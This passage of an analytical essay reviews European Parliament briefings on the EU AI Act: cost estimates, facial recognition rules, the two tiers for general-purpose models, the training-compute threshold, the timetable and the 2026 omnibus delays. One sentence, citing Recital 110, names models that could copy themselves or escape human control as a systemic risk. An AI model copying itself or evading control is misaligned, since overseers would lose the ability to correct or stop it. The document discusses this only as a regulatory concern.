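In the September 2024 edition, Madiega still writes, in the present tense, that according to Ebers and colleagues people "have no right to complain", and his description of the final text mentions neither new right. A member of parliament who relied on the briefing alone would wrongly conclude that people still cannot complain. The criticism about suing providers still holds.

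### What compliance would cost

The Centre for Data Innovation estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It expected small and medium-sized companies in particular to avoid building high-risk systems. Experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and other economists challenged the estimate. Madiega doesn't give their reasons.

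Any such total depends heavily on assumptions about how many systems count as high-risk, because the lower levels cost companies little or nothing, and about how much of the required work companies would do anyway. A maker of medical devices already tests and documents its products, while a start-up selling hiring software may have to set up the whole process from scratch. The centre's worry about small companies is therefore plausible even if its total is wrong.

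Madiega repeats the €31 billion estimate in all four editions, although the bill had changed a great deal by September 2024. The narrower definition and the filter should have lowered the cost, but lawmakers had also added duties, such as a fundamental rights impact assessment for some high-risk systems. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the cost of the law that passed.

In a win for small companies, every EU country must now set up at least one regulatory sandbox, as the Digital SME Alliance had asked. The wider complaint about cost remains. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding and that the omnibus mostly postponed the problem.

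### Facial recognition

Madiega's 2019 briefing listed facial recognition as a possible subject for legislation, and his 2020 ideas paper included it in a table of initiatives. In September 2021 he and his colleague Hendrik Mildebrath wrote about it at length. They accept that the technology benefits public safety, but warn that it is intrusive and prone to error, and that it risks discrimination and ubiquitous surveillance.

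The Commission's proposal treated facial recognition very differently depending on who was using it and why. It would have banned live facial recognition by police in public places, unless a national government chose to allow it for important security reasons and a court or other authority approved its use. Shops, schools and transport companies could have used facial recognition after a conformity assessment, subject to existing privacy law. Systems that sort people into categories by their faces would have been subject only to transparency requirements.

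Even the EU institutions were divided. The EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces. National home affairs ministers, according to Madiega, feared that the act would restrict the police too much. In October 2021 the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution against police use of facial recognition in public, as Inside Privacy reported. The digital rights group CDT Europe (2023) criticised the draft ban for its broad exceptions, which the Council had by then proposed to extend.

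The June 2023 and September 2024 editions together show how the Parliament's demands fared:

| Use | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Ban with exceptions | Full ban | Ban with exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk | Ban, except for severe crime with a judge's prior approval | High-risk |
| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Transparency duties | Ban | Ban, with an exception for some police work |
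| Emotion recognition | Transparency duties | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, high-risk elsewhere |
| Face databases built by indiscriminate scraping | No specific ban | Ban | Ban |

The Parliament gained most on uses that the Commission had barely regulated, but it lost on police use of live identification. Madiega lists three exceptions under which the final act allows it: searching for missing people and victims of abduction or sexual exploitation, preventing certain substantial and imminent threats, and identifying suspects in serious crimes. These are close to the three exceptions the Commission proposed in 2021.

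The case for live facial recognition is strong in any single emergency, such as the search for an abducted child. But the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past to find one person, and a city that has installed them for emergencies can use them for other things if the safeguards fail. The act doesn't apply to AI used for national security, so its limits wouldn't cover an intelligence service that scanned the same crowd.

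## General-purpose AI and putting the Act into practice, 2023–2025

The AI Act's risk levels depend on what a provider intends its system to do, but a large language model has no single intended purpose. The same model can write poems, tutor children or rank job applicants, depending on what other companies build with it. Madiega (2023) reports in *General-purpose artificial intelligence* scientists' warning that a law based on intended purpose would therefore have a loophole, because it would regulate particular uses of such models but not the models themselves. He wrote the note in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and three months before the Parliament voted on its position.

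Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, a start-up that built hiring software on another company's language model would have had to check the model's training data for bias, though it would probably never have seen the data. The company that trained the model could have checked the data, but it had no duty to because it didn't intend the model for hiring.

Business groups disliked the uncertainty too. In the June 2023 edition of his legislative briefing, Madiega reports the European Enterprises Alliance's view that companies offering general-purpose or open-source models couldn't tell what they would be responsible for if a customer used one for a high-risk purpose. The Big Data Value Association asked how the act would treat pre-trained components from other manufacturers.

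The March note uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) confusingly. Madiega divides AI into "narrow" systems, which do one task, and AGI, and describes models like ChatGPT as a new wave of AGI technologies. Most people use AGI to mean something much more capable. The final act doesn't use the term, and instead defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that learns from a large amount of data by self-supervision (for example, by predicting the next word), can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A model can meet this definition and still be far worse than a person at most things.

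### Four academic remedies

Madiega summarises four academic proposals for closing the loophole. All four would extend the act to general-purpose AI, but they differ on who should bear the duties and whether the duties should be binding.

Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for general-purpose AI, with binding duties suited to it. They also wanted a system like the one in the Digital Services Act for monitoring systemic risk.

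Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the act to focus on specific high-risk applications, with duties on transparency, risk management and non-discrimination. They also wanted to extend the Digital Services Act's content rules to general-purpose AI. Users could report illegal output, and the company would have to act on their reports. Reports from approved organisations, known as trusted flaggers, would get priority.

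Engler and Renda preferred soft law, such as a voluntary code of conduct, for the companies that make the models. They also wanted to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on models they can reach only through an API, which lets them send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Madiega doesn't give their reason, but presumably a company with only that access can't inspect the model well enough to vouch for it.

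Küspert, Moës and Dunlop were more concerned with making the rules last. They wanted lawmakers to allow for long supply chains, open-source releases and different business models. Their proposal is compatible with any of the other three.

The case for putting duties on the model's maker is that a flaw in the model can spread to every product built on it, and the maker is best placed to find it. The drawback is that the maker must guard against uses it can't foresee, most of which are harmless. Putting duties on applications avoids this problem, but it leaves the start-up in the hiring example dependent on what the maker chooses to disclose. Madiega doesn't say which proposal he prefers.

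### From the Parliament's layers to two tiers

The Commission's proposal had no specific rules on general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council proposed to add some, but left the Commission to set the actual requirements later. The Parliament went further in June 2023, with rules in layers:

- Makers of any foundation model, as the Parliament called these models, would have to assess and mitigate its risks, meet design and environmental requirements, and register it in an EU database. They would also have to give companies building on the model the information they needed to comply with the act.
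- Makers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had made the content, design the model so that it didn't produce illegal content, and publish information about copyrighted training data.

The final act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to Madiega's September 2024 edition, every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including the technical documentation, unless their models pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk, the second tier, must also assess and mitigate those risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents.

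The Parliament therefore won binding rules for all general-purpose models, but the most demanding duty it sought, to assess and mitigate risks, now covers only the most capable ones. The result is closest to what Helberger and Diakopoulos had proposed. It also partly resembles Engler and Renda's idea, since providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties themselves are binding, and a provider of a systemic-risk model that doesn't follow the code must show that it complies another way.

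### The compute threshold

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from counting the work for each parameter and token. The computer needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For two models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate gives:

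- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

A model trained on that much text reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also reach it if trained on around 24 trillion tokens.

Madiega's September 2024 edition gives the correct number but the wrong unit. He explains FLOPs as floating-point operations "per second" and adds in an endnote that they measure a computer's processing speed. The act counts the total number of operations used in training, however long it takes. The mistake is easy to make because engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for both. Elsewhere in the same sentence, he correctly refers to "total computing power".

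Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days, and a thousand would take nearly four months. The act treats the two resulting models the same because it counts total operations. Madiega's definition requires 10²⁵ operations per second, so a developer would need ten billion of these chips running at once, and no model would have qualified.

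The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the second tier if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, using criteria such as the training data, the number of users and the degree of autonomy. Madiega notes that the threshold should change as technology changes.

### Academic criticism of the final text

Hacker welcomed the final act but thought the threshold was too high. Madiega doesn't give Hacker's reasons. One good argument for this view is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so models just under the threshold get more powerful each year. The main argument for a high threshold is that it spares smaller developers the cost of the second tier. An executive order by President Biden set the US reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly meets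 Hacker's concern, but only if the Commission knows enough about those models to use it.

Hacker also criticised the rest of the act. He thought it fitted poorly with existing sector-specific laws, which would create needless red tape, and that compliance would be expensive, especially for small companies making narrow AI models. He also wanted European supervision of remote biometric identification, in case some national governments evaded the limits on it.

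Other academics wanted further rules. Helberger and her co-authors asked for more rights that people harmed by AI could use themselves, protection for workers, legislation on the environmental impact of training models, and clearer conditions for the research exemption. Kutterer argued that regulators would need a systematic way of relating a model's capabilities to its level of risk. The number of operations used to train a model can't provide that, because it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

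### Catastrophic risk and calls for a pause

Madiega says very little about the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the March 2023 note, one sentence reports that AI experts wanted a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the June 2023 edition of the briefing, one sentence covers both the fear that AI poses risks to society similar to those of nuclear weapons and the calls for a pause, which civil society organisations and technology executives had by then joined. He also mentions that EU lawmakers had called for a summit on controlling advanced AI. He doesn't explain why some people wanted a pause or what the objections were.

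The September 2024 edition mentions neither the nuclear comparison nor the pause. Madiega describes systemic risk there in general terms, as harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and his example of a serious incident is a violation of fundamental rights. Recital 110 of the act is more specific, mentioning models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, models that could copy themselves, and problems in keeping models under human control.

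The format partly explains this, since Madiega's briefing describes the positions of the three institutions, and none of them included a pause. But lawmakers created the second tier because they thought the most capable models might cause large-scale harm, and a member reading the briefing would have struggled to work out what kind of harm they had in mind.

### The 2024 timetable and the Parliament's powers

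The September 2024 edition sets out when each part of the act was due to apply, counting from 1 August 2024. The bans were to apply first, after six months, and the duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products last, after three years. Madiega calls timely standards "key" to making the act work. In the meantime, he reports, the EU was encouraging voluntary codes of conduct and an "AI pact" to limit the harms of generative AI. He also reports that academics worried the groups writing the standards and codes might be unrepresentative and deal poorly with fundamental rights.

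Much of the Act's detail was still to be settled, and Madiega reminds members that they could object to some of it. He mentions the Parliament's powers over harmonised standards, delegated acts and implementing acts together, though they differ considerably in strength. The Parliament can veto a delegated act, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend parts of a law. It can also object to an implementing act, which sets out how to apply a law, but the Commission can still adopt it. The Parliament could therefore block a change to the compute threshold, which the Commission can make by delegated act, but not the approval of a code of practice, which takes an implementing act.

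### Who wrote the 2025 notes

The September 2024 edition appears to be Madiega's last paper on the act. It is the newest EPRS briefing listed on the Parliament's tracking page, and the 2025 EPRS notes on the act and related policy are credited to other people. In their June 2025 timeline note, Marcelin and Killmayer expected the act to take at least three years to come fully into effect.

Marcelin and Cassetti (2025), in *AI and copyright*, took up one of the issues Madiega had left open at the end of his briefing. They reported that researchers still saw legal uncertainty in training GPAI models on copyrighted material, despite the AI Act and the EU's copyright directive. In September, Niestadt (2025) covered the Commission's April 2025 plan for investment, infrastructure and skills, and described the Commission's growing attention to competitiveness after it had concentrated on rules for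 using AI.

### What happened to the timetable

The early dates held fairly well, but the later ones did not:

| Step | Date in the September 2024 edition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans apply | February 2025 | Applied from 2 February 2025 |
| Standards for high-risk systems | January 2025 | First one published in October 2026 |
| GPAI code of practice | May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |
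| GPAI duties apply | August 2025 | Applied from 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The code of practice was about ten weeks late, which left providers three weeks to study it before their duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, made up of national government representatives, confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code was adequate, according to *AI Act*, a calendar by the law firm Arendt.

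A provider that follows the code still has less protection than one that follows a harmonised standard. Only a standard brings a presumption of compliance, as Marcelin explains in the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline note, *AI Act* (2025). By then the Commission had not asked for standards on GPAI models.

In May 2023, the Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for high-risk systems. Marcelin gives the original deadline as April 2025, three months later than the date in Madiega's briefing. The bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The standard published in October 2026 covers quality management, and the others are still in preparation.

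### The omnibus

The missing standards were one of the main reasons for delaying the high-risk duties. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce those duties. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the Parliament's press service. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*.

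The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Only 49 members had abstained on the original act. The Council approved the deal by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Marcelin's update dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, which must be a mistake, because the Parliament hadn't voted by then.

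The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and a year for those built into regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026 as the original date for both, but Madiega's briefing shows that the original date for systems built into products was August 2027.

Companies had a fair case for a delay, since it is hard to build a product to a standard that does not yet exist. But job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection because others missed their deadlines. The new dates could also slip, because most of the standards are still unfinished.

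Besides changing dates, the omnibus added bans, including one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of people, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum says it also gives companies more freedom to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

Lawmakers also responded to the complaints about overlapping laws and small companies. In its March 2026 position, the Parliament wanted lighter duties under the AI Act for products, such as medical devices and toys, that sector laws already cover. It wanted companies that outgrow the small-business category to keep some of their support. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends the EU's machinery and aviation safety regulations as well as the act. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

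### Enforcement by late 2026

Madiega wrote in 2024 that the rules for general-purpose AI and the penalties would both apply after twelve months. This was slightly too simple, because the Act exempted providers of general-purpose AI from fines for a further year, until 2 August 2026. Enforcement of most of the other rules then in force also began on that date.

The Commission's AI Office supervises GPAI models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), a panel of experts advises the AI Office and helps national authorities on request. A separate forum of members from industry, small companies, civil society and universities advises the Commission and the AI Board.

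Four months is too short to judge how well any of this works. National authorities can so far enforce the bans and the transparency duties, but not the requirements for high-risk systems, which make up much of the act. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as AI-made.
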